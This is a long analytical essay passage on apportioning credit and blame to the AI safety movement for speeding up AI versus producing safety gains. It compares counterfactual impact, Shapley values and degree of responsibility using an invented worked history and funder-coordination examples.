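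Field-builders don't always follow the rule when they report their own successes. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* cites as evidence the funder's 2023 survey of 329 people who were working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. When asked for their four main career influences, 60% named a programme or organisation that the funder supported. The respondents included employees of AI companies. The essay also presents the careers of Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Gabriel Wu, who works on alignment at OpenAI, as examples of success. If their work counts in favour of field-building, anything they do to improve their employers' products counts against it. That effect may be small, since both are in safety roles, but the essay doesn't estimate it. It says only that field-building can do harm, and that thoughtful people will do much more good than harm.

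The survey also shows the other boundary problem. Each respondent could name four influences, so crediting each one with the whole career counts the same researcher several times. University groups appeared on 25% of the lists, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours on 20%, and Yudkowsky's writing on 11%. Nanda's list includes Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, a summer programme, a student group at Cambridge, a call with 80,000 Hours and three internships. The funder also warns that it found its respondents partly through the programmes, and that people who knew who was asking may have thought first of the programmes it paid for.

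Training programmes face the same question about who counts as working on safety and who on capabilities. Someone from MATS, which trains safety researchers, reported in the same discussion that eight of its alumni work in safety roles for every one in a capabilities role. Another commenter, citing an analysis of MATS alumni, put the ratio at about 33 to one. A third objected that the safety count includes people who only make current systems behave better. If their methods will fail on much more capable systems, that commenter would count much of their work as capabilities research. A survey of job titles can't settle this disagreement, because it is about how to classify the work.

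### Judging what people do together

Judging the movement's members one at a time can leave nobody responsible, which is one reason to judge the movement as a group. That is why Parfit (1984), in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, judged acts as members of a set and condemned both of the men who shoot the same victim at once. Tomlin (2022), in *Impure Non-Identity Problem*, uses a version in which five men stab Julius Caesar and any single wound would be enough to kill him.

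If merely taking part put an act in the set, posting on LessWrong might make someone responsible for ChatGPT. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* instead requires the act to be causally connected to the harm, even if it didn't change the outcome. Each senator who stabbed Caesar is in the set because each stab wounded him, but a senator who only attended the meeting is not. By this standard, the set of people who accelerated AI is much smaller than the movement. It includes whoever introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel, but probably not a philosopher who wrote about AI risk and influenced no founder or funder. A different but overlapping set of people produced the safety gains.

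Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Moral Mathematics*, objected that Parfit assumed an easy, practical way to get from the total effects of a set of acts to responsibility for each act. This is easy with the five stabs, because everyone did the same thing with the same aim. It is harder with twenty years of essays, grants and job offers. Even if we knew that together they brought AI forward by a year, we would know almost nothing about whether a particular grant was wrong.

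Parfit later changed his mind, writing in *What We Together Do* (1988), a draft he marked as very rough, that the mistake had been his and that we never need to appeal to the effects of what we together do. He discussed a case with the same structure as Alice and Bob's donations, where two people settle on the second-best outcome and neither can improve it by switching alone. Parfit thought they could still have acted wrongly together, just as a group can be strong when each member is weak. But only individuals make decisions, so only individuals can deserve blame, and if each of them is blameless, so is the pair. On this view, it could be true that the movement should have acted differently even though nobody in it is to blame.

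Parfit thought people in this position could usually find the better outcome by predicting each other. Two people who both want the best result, and know this about each other, will both aim for it because it is the obvious choice. They fail if one has good reason to expect the other to settle for second-best. In Parfit's example, a credible joker tells them to expect this. In the dispute over AI companies, each company had real evidence that the others would race.

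Ngo's advice to act as if choosing for many people is partly a response to this problem. *What just happened?* gives six reasons for it:

- Your choice sets a norm for the field.
- Other people will copy it.
- Underestimating your influence is a worse mistake than overestimating it.
- Someone who was right about AI risk is more likely to be right about other things, so their work may matter more than most people's.
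- Other people are reaching their decisions by similar reasoning.
- There is a moral intuition, associated with Immanuel Kant, that we should act only in ways we could want everyone to act.

Setting norms and being copied are ordinary effects, which belong in any careful estimate of counterfactual impact. The other considerations go beyond such effects. For example, if people reason similarly, someone who decides to race learns something about what others like him are deciding, even if he can't influence them. Ngo thinks people who followed the advice would be less likely to join a company they consider unethical in the hope of reducing its harm, and less likely to justify racing by saying that they are the good guys. He admits that the principle is blunt, but would rather people overapplied it.

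Parfit warns in his draft that overapplying it, by ignoring what other people will in fact do, can be disastrous. Alice would make things worse by switching to the better plan if Bob didn't follow. Likewise, a safety researcher who turns down a job as if hundreds of colleagues were doing the same may leave it to someone less careful.

The deeper objection is that nobody controls the group. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* argues that before blaming people for underestimating their power, critics have to rule out that there were too few of them. If winning a dispute inside a company takes half the staff and only 5% agree with you, recruiting makes more sense than fighting. The leading companies couldn't have controlled the race either. In July 2024 Meta's open model Llama 3.1 was one point behind Anthropic's best on Epoch AI's capabilities index, and a year later xAI's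 Grok 4 had drawn level with OpenAI's o3. From then on, a promise by three companies to stop would have needed at least two more companies to join.

Kulveit adds that most people can't keep giving up money and status for long, as Ngo's strategy requires, so they come to believe whatever makes the rewarding choice seem harmless. Ngo answers that he is mainly trying to change a few leaders, because their example makes it easier for others. He also wants individuals to ask for honest public accounts of what happened and use the answers to decide whom to work for, fund and associate with, without any central judgment of the group.

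Some groups can act together, such as a foundation through its board or a company's safety team by resigning as one. Strangers can create that ability, for example with a pledge that takes effect only once enough people have signed it. It is reasonable to judge such a group by the options it had as a group. The movement as a whole rarely had this ability, so the fact that its members could have done better together is a weak reason to blame them, except for those who could have organised the others and didn't try.

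### Four baselines

Suppose a village doctor cures 50 people in a year. Her contribution has several correct values, depending on the alternative we compare it with. If the village would otherwise have had no doctor, she contributed 50 cures. If she would have lived there without practising, she contributed 40, because her neighbours would still have asked for advice and 10 of them would have recovered. If the health service would have sent another doctor who would have cured 45, she contributed 5. If she could have cured 70 by running a vaccination clinic instead, she contributed minus 20.

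The same four comparisons are available for the movement.

| Baseline | What happens in the imagined history | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Its members never take up AI risk, and nobody replaces them | Everything that depended on the movement |
| Silent | They hold the same views and do some research, but don't warn or recruit | The effect of publicity and field-building |
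| Replaced | Other people raise the alarm some years later | The head start, for safety and for acceleration |
| Best alternative | The movement makes the best choices open to it | How far it fell short |

Comparing the world with one where the movement was absent also requires assumptions about what people would have done instead. If Amodei had never worried about AI risk, he might have left the field, or he might have trained language models for somebody else. Nanda says he was planning to go into finance and nearly accepted an offer from the trading firm Jane Street. Without the movement, he would probably have become a trader and not done his safety research. For a researcher who would otherwise have gone to Google to train larger models, the movement's absence would have reduced safety research and sped up AI.

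The baseline in which Yudkowsky stays silent has a partial precedent. His institute, MIRI, stopped publishing most of its research by default because it worried about advancing capabilities. If he had stayed silent about the danger itself, he would have inspired fewer founders but also fewer safety researchers, and the comparison depends on which effect was larger.

Under the replaced baseline, the years gained count toward both credit and blame, because later advocates would also have had to explain that AGI was possible and powerful, and some of their readers would have wanted to build it. The field-building essay seems to assume that replacements would have come late or not at all, since its author expects a world without the movement would have had less time to prepare usefully.

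Comparing what the safety movement did with the best alternative can never give a positive result, because no choice beats the best one. The comparison therefore can't show that the movement did good, even if it did a lot of good. This comparison still matters most for blame, and much of Ngo's criticism depends on it, as when he asks what should have happened. Defenders often answer him by describing a world with no safety movement, but he could accept everything they say about that world and still keep his criticism.

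### Other people's conduct in the baseline

The Shapley value needs a baseline for every possible group, so it requires an assumption about what the people outside each group would have done. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, propose assuming, as a general rule for harmful outcomes, that everyone outside the group acts in whatever way makes the harm least likely.

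Their example is two self-driving cars approaching a junction in the snow. If neither brakes, they certainly crash. A car that brakes may still slide, with a probability of 0.2 for the first car and 0.6 for the second, and they crash only if neither stops. Suppose neither brakes. The table shows the probability of a crash if the cars in each group behave as they really did and any others brake.

| Cars that behave as they did | Chance of a crash |
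|---|---|
| Both | 1 |
| Only the first | 0.6 |
| Only the second | 0.2 |
| Neither | 0.12 |

Even if both cars had braked, the snow would have caused a crash with probability 0.12, so 0.88 is left to divide between them. The first car adds 0.48 to the chance of a crash if it is added first and 0.8 if it is added second, so its share is the average, 0.64. The second car's share is 0.24. The first car's share is larger because its better brakes gave it a better chance of preventing the crash.

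Other baselines give different shares. If a car outside the group is absent from the junction, there is nothing to hit, and each car gets half of the whole crash. If a car outside the group does what it actually did, the chance of a crash is always 1, and neither car gets any share. Mu and Najib's rule avoids leaving both cars with no share, and it rules out the excuse that somebody else would have done the same. Applied to a race between companies, the rule would compare each company's conduct with a world in which its rivals held back. That comparison is better for judging conduct than for estimating effects, since the rivals might never have held back.

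For good outcomes, Mu and Najib suggest that one could assume the opposite, that everyone outside the group does whatever makes the good outcome most likely. They expect the rule's main properties to still hold, but don't prove it. Awkwardly, the cars would then get no credit even for driving as well as possible. If both brake, they pass safely with a probability of 0.88, but that is already the baseline. Any worse driving gives them negative credit. If neither car brakes, the credit for a safe passage is −0.64 for one car and −0.24 for the other, which is the blame for the crash with a minus sign. Subtracting the blame from that credit would count the same bad driving twice.

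One of their worked examples instead keeps the original assumption for the good outcome, so the other car is assumed not to brake. Two careful drivers then get 0.64 and 0.24 of credit for passing safely, and no blame. This is more generous, but it measures credit from the worst possible driving and blame from the best possible driving. The pair's net score would be zero if they had a 44% chance of passing safely, halfway between the worst and best they could do, and there is no reason to treat that point as the line between doing good and doing harm.

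The subtraction *G* − *cA* has the same weakness when applied to the movement. If we assume other people do as little harm and as little good as possible, the movement gets blamed for AI that Google would have built anyway and credited with research that universities would have paid for anyway. If we assume they do as much good as possible, the movement gets no credit. The subtraction is valid only if both terms use the same forecast of what Google, universities and everyone else would actually have done. That forecast may be wrong, but an error in it will at least affect both terms.

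## One history, several verdicts: a worked comparison

This section uses one invented history to show how much the verdict can depend on the choice of method, actors and baseline. The numbers were chosen for easy arithmetic and are not estimates of anything the real movement did.

The history has three actors: the movement, the founders of the new AI companies (DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic), and large companies such as Google and Microsoft. All three act. The acceleration does 12 units of harm, where a unit is some fixed change in the chance of catastrophe, and any one of the three acting alone would cause all 12. The safety gains are worth 6 units, so the world ends up 6 units worse off. Those gains need both the movement, which supplies researchers and ideas, and the founders, who supply jobs and models to study. Suppose everyone agrees on all of this and disagrees only about the movement's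 share.

### Three verdicts on the same facts

Without the movement, the founders and the large companies would still have caused all the acceleration, but there would have been no safety gains. The movement's counterfactual impact is therefore 0 on acceleration and 6 on safety, a net of +6.

The movement's Shapley value is the average of what it adds across the six orders in which the three could join. In two orders the movement joins first, adding all 12 units of harm and no gains. In three it joins after the founders, when the harm is already done, and adds the 6 units of gains. In the remaining order it joins after the companies but before the founders, and adds nothing. The average is (−12 − 12 + 6 + 6 + 6 + 0)/6, or −1. Calculating gains and harm separately gives the same figure, since half of the 6 units of gains minus a third of the 12 units of harm is −1.

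The actors actually arrived in only one order, with the movement first. A historian who scored each actor by what it added on arrival would give the movement −12, the founders +6 and the companies 0. The founders' +6 would then depend entirely on the movement, which would receive all the blame.

The movement's degree of responsibility for the acceleration is 1/3, because two other actors would have to hold back before the movement became decisive. Its degree for the safety gains is 1, because it is already decisive for them. Chockler and Halpern defined the measure for single outcomes. If we extend it by multiplying each degree by the size of the outcome, the movement's net is 6 × 1 − 12 × 1/3, or +2.

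| Actor | Counterfactual impact | Shapley value | Weighted by degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement | +6 | −1 | +2 |
| Founders | +6 | −1 | +2 |
| Large companies | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| Sum of the three | +12 | −6 | 0 |

Two actors had positive counterfactual impact and none had negative impact, even though the world ended up 6 units worse off. Only the values in the Shapley column sum to that loss.

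The Shapley value is the same whether we ask what the actors produced or what they could have prevented. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (Baier, Funke and Majumdar, 2021) starts from prevention. In one of its definitions, a group is responsible for an event if it could have avoided the event by acting differently while everyone else behaved as they did, and no smaller part of the group could have. For the acceleration, the only such group is all three actors together. For the safety gains, the movement and the founders are each such a group on their own. Using the Shapley value to divide responsibility for each result, as the paper does, again gives the movement a third of the harm and half of the gains. The two calculations always agree because each order in which the actors could join corresponds to the reverse order in which they could leave.

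### Why the verdicts reverse

The same sums work for any sizes. Suppose any one of *n* actors could have caused a harm *H*, with *n* at least 2, and a gain *G* needed all of *m* actors. For an actor involved in both:

*Counterfactual net = G*

*Shapley net = G/m − H/n*

*Net weighted by degree of responsibility = G − H/n*

Counterfactual impact assigns the actor none of the harm, because others would have caused it anyway, and all of the gain, because the gain required the actor. The Shapley value assigns the actor a share of each. The degree of responsibility assigns a share of the harm but all of the gain. In any case with this structure, counterfactual impact is therefore the most favourable to the actor and the Shapley value the least.

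Whether the verdicts also differ in sign depends on the sizes of the gains and the harm. With a harm of 12 units and the same three actors, the Shapley net is positive only if the gains exceed 8 units, and the responsibility-weighted net only if they exceed 4. The example's gains are 6 units, so the Shapley net is negative and the responsibility-weighted net is positive. The movement's net would be positive under all three methods if the gains were worth 10 units, but only under counterfactual impact if they were worth 3.

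We can also put the thresholds in terms of *c*, the harm done by each year of acceleration. Suppose the 12 units of harm come from three years of acceleration at 4 units a year. For other values of *c*, the world's net result is 6 − 3*c*, the movement's Shapley net is 3 − *c*, and its responsibility-weighted net is 6 − *c*. At 2.5 units a year, the world is 1.5 units worse off but the movement's Shapley net is +0.5, because the companies, which contributed nothing to safety, are assigned a third of the harm.

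None of the methods always gives the movement a better score than the others do. Suppose instead that the harm is worth 6 and needed both the movement and the founders, while the gain is worth 12 and any one of the three actors would have brought it about, so the world is 6 units better off. The movement's counterfactual net is −6, because the harm depended on it and the gain didn't. Its Shapley net is 12/3 − 6/2, or +1, and its responsibility-weighted net is 12/3 − 6, or −2. Defenders who say "AI was coming anyway, but safety research needed us" are describing the original structure, while critics who say that somebody would have studied safety eventually, but that nobody else would have paid for GPT-3, are describing something close to the reversed one.

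*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) describes 100 fishermen on a lake where the fish will die out if at least ten of them overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, so each does too, and the fish die out. Each fisherman's counterfactual impact is zero, and his Shapley value is 1/100 of the loss. His degree of responsibility is 1/91, because 90 others would have to stop before his own choice made a difference. In general, if a result needs any *t* of *n* equal actors and all *n* take part, each has a Shapley share of 1/*n* and a degree of responsibility of 1/(*n* − *t* + 1).

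The next table uses this rule to vary how many actors each result needed, keeping the harm at 12 and the gains at 6.

| Acceleration needs | Safety gains need | Counterfactual net | Shapley net | Responsibility-weighted net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three actors | Movement and founders | +6 | −1 | +2 |
| Any two of the three | Movement and founders | +6 | −1 | 0 |
| All three | Movement and founders | −6 | −1 | −6 |
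| Any one of the three | Either movement or founders | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| All three | Either movement or founders | −12 | −1 | −9 |

The net Shapley value is the same in all these cases, because the actors behind each result remain interchangeable. Counterfactual impact ranges from +6 to −12. Whether the movement was replaceable therefore doesn't affect its Shapley value here, but changing the number of actors counted would affect it a great deal.

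Friedenberg and Halpern answer the fishermen's problem in terms of blame. They first ask how blameworthy the group is, given how hard it would have been for its members to coordinate, whether or not they wanted to. They then use the Shapley value to divide that blame. If no two fishermen spoke the same language, the group would have little blame to divide.

In the invented history, no one or two of the actors could have prevented the acceleration, so any blame belongs first to all three together. As in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula for individuals, blame shrinks as the cost of the alternative approaches a maximum, *N*. Suppose a binding agreement among the three would have cost 1 on a scale where *N* is 10. The group's degree of blame is then 0.9, and the movement's share is 0.3. If rivalry and distrust pushed the cost up to 9, the movement's share would be about 0.03. Multiplied by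 the 12 units of harm, these shares come to 3.6 and 0.4 units. The movement's share of the safety gains is 3 units, so on this comparison its blame outweighs its credit only if the cost of agreement was low. The comparison favours the movement, though, because it discounts the harm for difficulty but not the gains.

### Changing one assumption at a time

The invented history makes the large companies perfect substitutes for the movement. If instead only *a* of the 12 units of harm would have happened without the movement, its counterfactual net is *a* − 6. Its Shapley net is −1 − ⅔(12 − *a*), because it adds 12 − *a* units of harm even when it joins second or third. To use the degree of responsibility, we have to split the harm into *a* units that any actor could have caused and 12 − *a* that needed the movement. The net is then ⅔*a* − 6.

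If the 12 units are three years of acceleration and the others would have managed two, *a* is 8. The movement's counterfactual net is then +2, which is 6 units of safety minus 4 units for the extra year. This net turns negative when *a* falls below 6, meaning the movement alone caused more than a year and a half of acceleration. The responsibility-weighted net turns negative when *a* falls below 9, and the Shapley net was already negative.

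All three formulas are linear in *a*, so a historian who is uncertain about *a* can use its average. If there is a 60% chance that the movement made no difference to acceleration and a 40% chance that it caused all of it, the average is 7.2. The nets are then +1.2 by counterfactual impact, −4.2 by the Shapley value and −1.2 by degree of responsibility. Two people who disagree about what would have happened can therefore get the same verdict if their averages are the same.

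Suppose the founders would also have produced *b* of the 6 units of safety gains without the movement, perhaps because they needed their models to behave. The movement's counterfactual net becomes 6 − *b*, its Shapley net −1 − *b*/2 and its responsibility-weighted net 2 − *b*. The counterfactual net stays positive as long as *b* is below 6, but moderate changes to both *a* and *b* can make it negative. If *a* is 9 and *b* is 4, the movement is charged with 3 units of harm and credited with only 2 of gains.

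Some of the harm may not be due to any of the three actors, just as Mu and Najib blame neither car for the chance of a crash that the snow would have caused anyway. Cheaper chips and university research might have brought some acceleration even if the movement, the founders and the companies had all held back. If that acceleration accounts for 3 of the 12 units of harm, the movement's net Shapley value rises to zero, and if it accounts for 6, to +1.

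The Shapley result also depends on how the actors are counted. Counting Google, Microsoft and Meta separately raises the number of actors who could each have caused the acceleration from three to five. Although nothing about the movement has changed, its share of the harm falls from 4 units to 2.4, and its Shapley net becomes +0.6.

Splitting the movement into separate actors can raise or lower its Shapley net. Suppose we count its writers and its funders as two equal actors, either of whom could have caused the acceleration alone, while the safety gains needed both of them and the founders. Each half gets a quarter of the harm and a third of the gains, for a net of −1, so the movement as a whole gets −2. In this case, the more pieces we split it into, the closer its total comes to −6, the net for the whole world. But if neither the writers nor the funders could have caused any acceleration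 without the other, the two halves together get only a sixth of the harm, or 2 units, and 4 units of the gains, for a net of +2.

The parts of the movement may also have done different things. Suppose one part only introduced founders to investors and the other only trained safety researchers. The first part's Shapley net is then −4 and the second's is +3. The total is still −1, but anyone deciding what to fund next would want to assess the parts separately.

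If we merge the movement with the founders, the merged actor gets half the harm and all the gains, so its Shapley net is 0. Its responsibility-weighted net is also 0, but its counterfactual net is +6 because the large companies would still have caused the acceleration. If we merge the large companies in too, all three methods give −6. When there is only one actor, the Shapley value equals counterfactual impact, as Sempere notes, and the degree of responsibility is 1 for everything.

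| Change to the invented history | Counterfactual net | Shapley net | Responsibility-weighted net |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +6 | −1 | +2 |
| Others would have caused 8 of the 12 units of harm | +2 | −3.7 | −0.7 |
| Others would have caused 4 of the 12 | −2 | −6.3 | −3.3 |
| Founders would have produced half the gains alone | +3 | −2.5 | −1 |
| Nobody could have avoided 6 of the 12 units of harm | +6 | +1 | +4 |
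| Large companies count as three actors | +6 | +0.6 | +3.6 |
| Movement counts as two actors, either able to accelerate AI | +6 each | −2 together | +3 each |
| Movement counts as two actors, able to accelerate AI only together | +6 each | +2 together | +2 each |
| Movement and founders count as one actor | +6 | 0 | 0 |
| All three count as one actor | −6 | −6 | −6 |
| Reversed structure (harm of 6, gain of 12) | −6 | +1 | −2 |

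The counterfactual verdict reverses when the estimate of what others would have done changes enough, or when the substitutes are counted as part of the same actor. The Shapley verdict depends on more factors: the sizes of the harm and the gains, how much of the harm was unavoidable, and how finely the analyst divides each actor. Better evidence could settle some of these, but not whether to count Google, Microsoft and Meta as one actor or three.

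People also argue about size, which none of the figures so far account for. The movement was tiny compared with Google, yet the Shapley value gives both a third of the acceleration. In Chockler and Halpern's weighted variant, an actor's degree of responsibility is its own weight divided by the sum of that weight and the weight of everything that has to change before the actor becomes decisive. If the companies have a weight of 4 and the other two actors have a weight of 1 each, the movement's degree of responsibility for the acceleration is 1/6. Its share of the harm falls from 4 units to 2, and its net rises to +4.

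The Shapley value usually accounts for size through the value function. Suppose acceleration requires total spending of at least 6 units, and the companies would spend 8, the founders 2 and the movement 1. The movement's money makes no difference to any group it joins, so the movement bears none of the harm and its Shapley net is +3. Its degree of responsibility depends on whether the companies could have spent less than 8. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) has a similar example, an election in which one person controls 8 votes and another controls 3, and both vote for the winner. The large voter's degree is 1. The small voter's is 1/2, because that voter would be decisive if the large one split the votes 4–4. Similarly, if the companies had spent only 3, the movement's 1 would have been decisive. The movement's degree is therefore 1/2, so it bears 6 units of harm and its net is 0.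 If the companies could only spend everything or nothing, the movement is not a cause of the acceleration and its net is +6.

### What the published verdicts assume

Published verdicts on the movement rarely name a method, but we can often work out which assumptions they need. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* says that the work of groups focused on catastrophic risks has been "very positive on net", even after deducting harms such as those done by Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted cryptocurrency fraudster who had been one of their big donors. The essay argues that a world without the movement would have had little extra time and less understanding of the risks, which puts *a* close to 12 and *b* close to 0. It also quotes Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organisation Redwood Research and likewise compares the present with a world that lacked such work. Both verdicts are counterfactual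 and fit the first row of the table. The same facts would support a negative Shapley verdict, but neither writer is trying to divide a total.

The commenter called field-building "strongly net negative" if it includes the foundings of the three companies, but including them isn't enough to produce that verdict in the invented history. Merging the movement with the founders leaves the counterfactual net at +6 and raises the Shapley net to 0. For a strongly negative result, the large companies must also have been slow without the movement and the founders, or acceleration must do much more than 12 units of harm. If the large companies alone would have caused only 4 of the 12 units, the merged actor's net is −2 by counterfactual impact and −4 by the Shapley value. So the commenter's main disagreement with the essay may be about what Google would have done, though the argument was about what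 counts as field-building.

Habryka's uncertainty about the sign suggests he thinks *G* and *H* are of similar size, in which case small changes to either can reverse the sign. He added that some field-building is predictably very good for the world and some predictably very bad. His rough test is whether it funnels people into places that reward them for building more powerful AI or gaining power themselves, or into places where their main incentive is to help others accurately understand what is happening. On his view, a single figure for the movement leaves out most of the information a funder needs, as with the −4 and the +3 above.

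A forum user called evalu, in *evalu's shortform*, credits Yudkowsky and other early figures with a "huge counterfactual impact" because they tied AI safety to careful reasoning. Without them, evalu thinks, people would still have taken up AI safety, but panic and conformity would have led them in unproductive directions. This uses the baseline in which others replace the movement, and the verdict depends on the replacements being worse. A reply largely agreed, but pointed out that effective altruists and people around GiveWell brought a careful culture of their own. If we count them as a separate actor who was also necessary for the safety gains, the movement's counterfactual net stays at +6, but its Shapley net falls from −1 to −2. If they could have supplied the same culture alone, the movement gets no counterfactual credit for it. Either way, the argument is about the quality of the safety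 field, so reaching a net verdict would also require a view about acceleration.

In *What just happened?*, Ngo doubts whether acceleration has been bad, so *c* could have either sign. If faster AI is good, the 12 units are a benefit and the movement's Shapley net is +7. If he is right that companies turned alignment research towards improving capabilities, *G* is lower whatever the sign of *c*. One commenter asked whether the world would be better off if no competent, funded team had made a sustained attempt to solve alignment. That question is about the movement's counterfactual impact on safety alone. Ngo could answer no and still hold that the same people sped up AI.

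henryaj, whose title suggests that being right about AI may have made things worse, needs *a* to be small, which fits his doubts that anyone else would have paid for the scaling. He compares the safety-minded founders with the physicist Leo Szilard, who realised that a nuclear chain reaction could make a bomb, kept his findings from other scientists and urged colleagues to do the same. But Szilard couldn't keep the secret by himself. In 1939 Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published its measurements of the neutrons released by fission despite his request. For that result *a* was high, and silence by one physicist gained little time. To show that the movement's silence would have gained more, henryaj would have to show that Google and others were further from building large language models than Paris was from the chain reaction.

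Some people have also proposed exchange rates between capabilities and safety, which are the closest thing in the debate to a common unit. In the discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, one commenter imagined 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a training programme that sent 500 people to each side. The ratio of capabilities to safety researchers would improve from 10:1 to 7:1. Someone from MATS guessed that a programme would break even if it produced one typical safety researcher for every hundred capabilities researchers, though one for every ten also seemed reasonable. The first figure would imply that one safety researcher does as much good as a hundred capabilities researchers do harm.

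At any rate near those, the programme is hugely positive by its own figure of eight alumni in safety for each one in capabilities, at least if the people it sends into capabilities are typical. The same rate can't settle the verdict on the whole movement, because founders and scaling leaders are not typical capabilities researchers. If one person who pushed through a much larger GPT-3 sped up AI as much as 5,000 ordinary researchers, it would take 50 safety researchers to offset that if each offsets 100 capabilities researchers. If each offsets only ten, it would take 500, which is most of the technical safety researchers working today.

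## Which method answers which question

The results of +6, −1 and +2 for the invented history all follow from the same facts, so finding more facts can't show which is right. The choice depends on how the answer will be used. A donor choosing next year's grants and a committee awarding prizes for past work need different figures, and neither figure shows whether anyone behaved badly.

### Choosing what to fund or join next

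People deciding where to work or give should use expected counterfactual impact, which compares the outcomes their options would probably lead to. The movement's share of the credit or blame for GPT-3 is irrelevant to that decision, because no choice made now can change when GPT-3 appeared.

In the 2026 discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, the essay's author argued that the size of past acceleration is also a poor guide to the future, because so many people with no interest in catastrophic risk now invest in AI that new field-building will probably speed it up much less than past field-building did. Some figures in *What just happened?* support this, though Ngo uses them to make a different point. AI investment accounted for 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, and five technology companies now spend more on capital projects than the whole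 world invests in producing oil and gas. Open Philanthropy's $30 million was about a fifth of the donations OpenAI received, but it would be less than a hundredth of one percent of what those five companies spend in a year.

Work can also have influence by relieving a shortage that money alone doesn't. Ngo thinks two current kinds of safety research do this. One is developing ways to supervise AI on tasks whose results people can't easily check. He expects it to produce valuable training data for today's models without being reliable for much more capable ones. The other is automating alignment research, which needs models that are good at research in general. He says that if companies had tried this a few years earlier, it could easily have led them to invent reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. He has no measurements of either effect. *Did the alignment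 community underestimate its power* quotes his list of present mistakes that resemble past ones, which includes this sort of research and trusting Anthropic the way people once trusted OpenAI.

The past still matters to a funder as evidence about people's judgment. Suppose a researcher expects a project to produce 6 units of safety gains and 2 units of harm from acceleration, for a net of +4. If people who reasoned in the same way have usually underestimated acceleration by a factor of four, the harm is 8 units and the net is −2. Sam Marks, the Anthropic team leader, accepts that he follows much the same policy as Christiano and Leike did, and says he would have made Christiano's choices. He declines to argue that this time will be different, and he agrees that he should change course if those choices made things worse, but he doubts that they did.

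*"Pessimization" is Just Ordinary Failure* doubts that there is any special pattern to correct for. "Pessimization" is Ngo's word for an organisation causing the opposite of its goal. The essay argues that ordinary failures explain most of his cases, and that people would learn more by studying the causes of each one. A funder who agrees would still want to correct forecasts, but would look for specific causes of error, such as an applicant whose salary depends on the answer, rather than mark down every forecast from the movement by the same amount.

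The main weakness of expected counterfactual impact is that the person estimating it often wants a particular result. Ngo would like the community to treat any appeal to a hard-to-check counterfactual as rationalisation unless the speaker has shown unusual integrity, for example by publicly criticising a boss's research plans. One commenter replied that they would rather have people try their best, with some rationalising, than have rules so strict that many good plans become unacceptable. The commenter seems right about how to decide what to do, because an action has consequences whether or not anyone estimates them. But funders can ask for estimates from people who gain nothing from the project. Marks similarly advises anyone considering a job at an AI company to talk it over with thoughtful people who don't work at one.

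Replaceability also affects which safety work is worth funding. Another commenter pointed out that companies have their own reasons to fix problems that customers and politicians notice, so an extra person working on those problems changes little. Someone who works on a danger nobody has noticed yet may change much more. A third replied that a problem can be obvious enough for a company to work on but not obvious enough for the world to wait for a solution. Working on visible problems therefore still has some value, though less than a simple count of results would suggest.

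### Coordinating several funders

Counterfactual impact is hard to use when several funders are deciding at once, because each one's best choice depends on the others'. In *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, David Manheim argues that relying on it also makes effective altruists bad partners. He objects to the phrase "non-EA money", which people use when they want an outsider to fund a project so they can keep their own money free. He thinks that if both sides want to prevent pandemics, they should aim for as much prevention as possible, whoever pays. He also thinks donors who say they saved a life for $5,000 forget the officials who collected the malaria data, the organisations that paid for distributing the nets, and the families who used them. He still considers bednets excellent value after everyone gets a share of the credit.

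His example of the wrong attitude is GiveWell, which estimated how far its malaria grants led the Global Fund and the American government's malaria programme to give less, and doesn't treat the displaced part of its spending as making a difference. But a donor needs to know how much of other funders' money its gift displaces, because the effect of such a gift is whatever those funders do with the money instead. GiveWell's approach is uncooperative only if it ignores the good that the displaced money does elsewhere.

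A commenter on Manheim's post adapted one of Manheim's examples to show that shares can also mislead. Three groups can each attempt the same project, with a 50% chance of success. An attempt costs 2 units, and success is worth 8. The expected net value is 2 units with one or two attempts, but only 1 with three. If all three groups try, each one's Shapley value is a third of a unit, so groups that join whenever their share is positive will make one attempt too many. Counterfactual impact can lead to the opposite mistake, as with the vaccine teams, if each group assumes that the other two will go ahead and so nobody tries.

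The commenter suggests that the groups talk and decide how many should try. If they want the same thing, they don't need shares to do that. Manheim replied that funders often control only their own budgets and can't choose the total. He added that, because they give money every year, none of them ever really moves last. Joint planning is therefore best for funders with the same goals, and shares become useful when their goals differ.

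GiveWell and the donor had different goals in the 2014 dilemma. The donor wanted SCI, which treats parasitic worms, to get more money than GiveWell thought it should. In Sempere's numerical version, both value $1 million for GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor people, at 1 unit. The donor values another $1 million for SCI at 2 units, but GiveWell values it at only 0.5, because SCI has already received most of what GiveWell thinks it can use well. Sempere supposes that without GiveWell's research, the donor would have chosen a charity worth only 0.2 units to the donor and 0.1 to GiveWell.

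Sempere then assigns GiveWell half the credit for whatever the donor gives to SCI, and lets the donor buy that half. If the donor gives SCI $660,000, GiveWell values the gift at 0.33 units, which is 0.23 more than it would have got from the bad charity, so it should sell its half for anything above about $115,000. By the same reasoning, the donor should pay up to about $560,000. The midpoint is about $340,000, which is the rest of the million. That money goes to GiveDirectly without passing through GiveWell.

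| What happens to the donor's $1 million | Extra for SCI | Extra for GiveDirectly | Value to the donor | Value to GiveWell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiveWell recommends $1 million less for SCI | $0 | $1 million | 1 | 1 |
| They split the money equally | $500,000 | $500,000 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| They agree on Sempere's price | $660,000 | $340,000 | 1.66 | 0.67 |
| The donor keeps quiet and gives late | $1 million | $0 | 2 | 0.5 |

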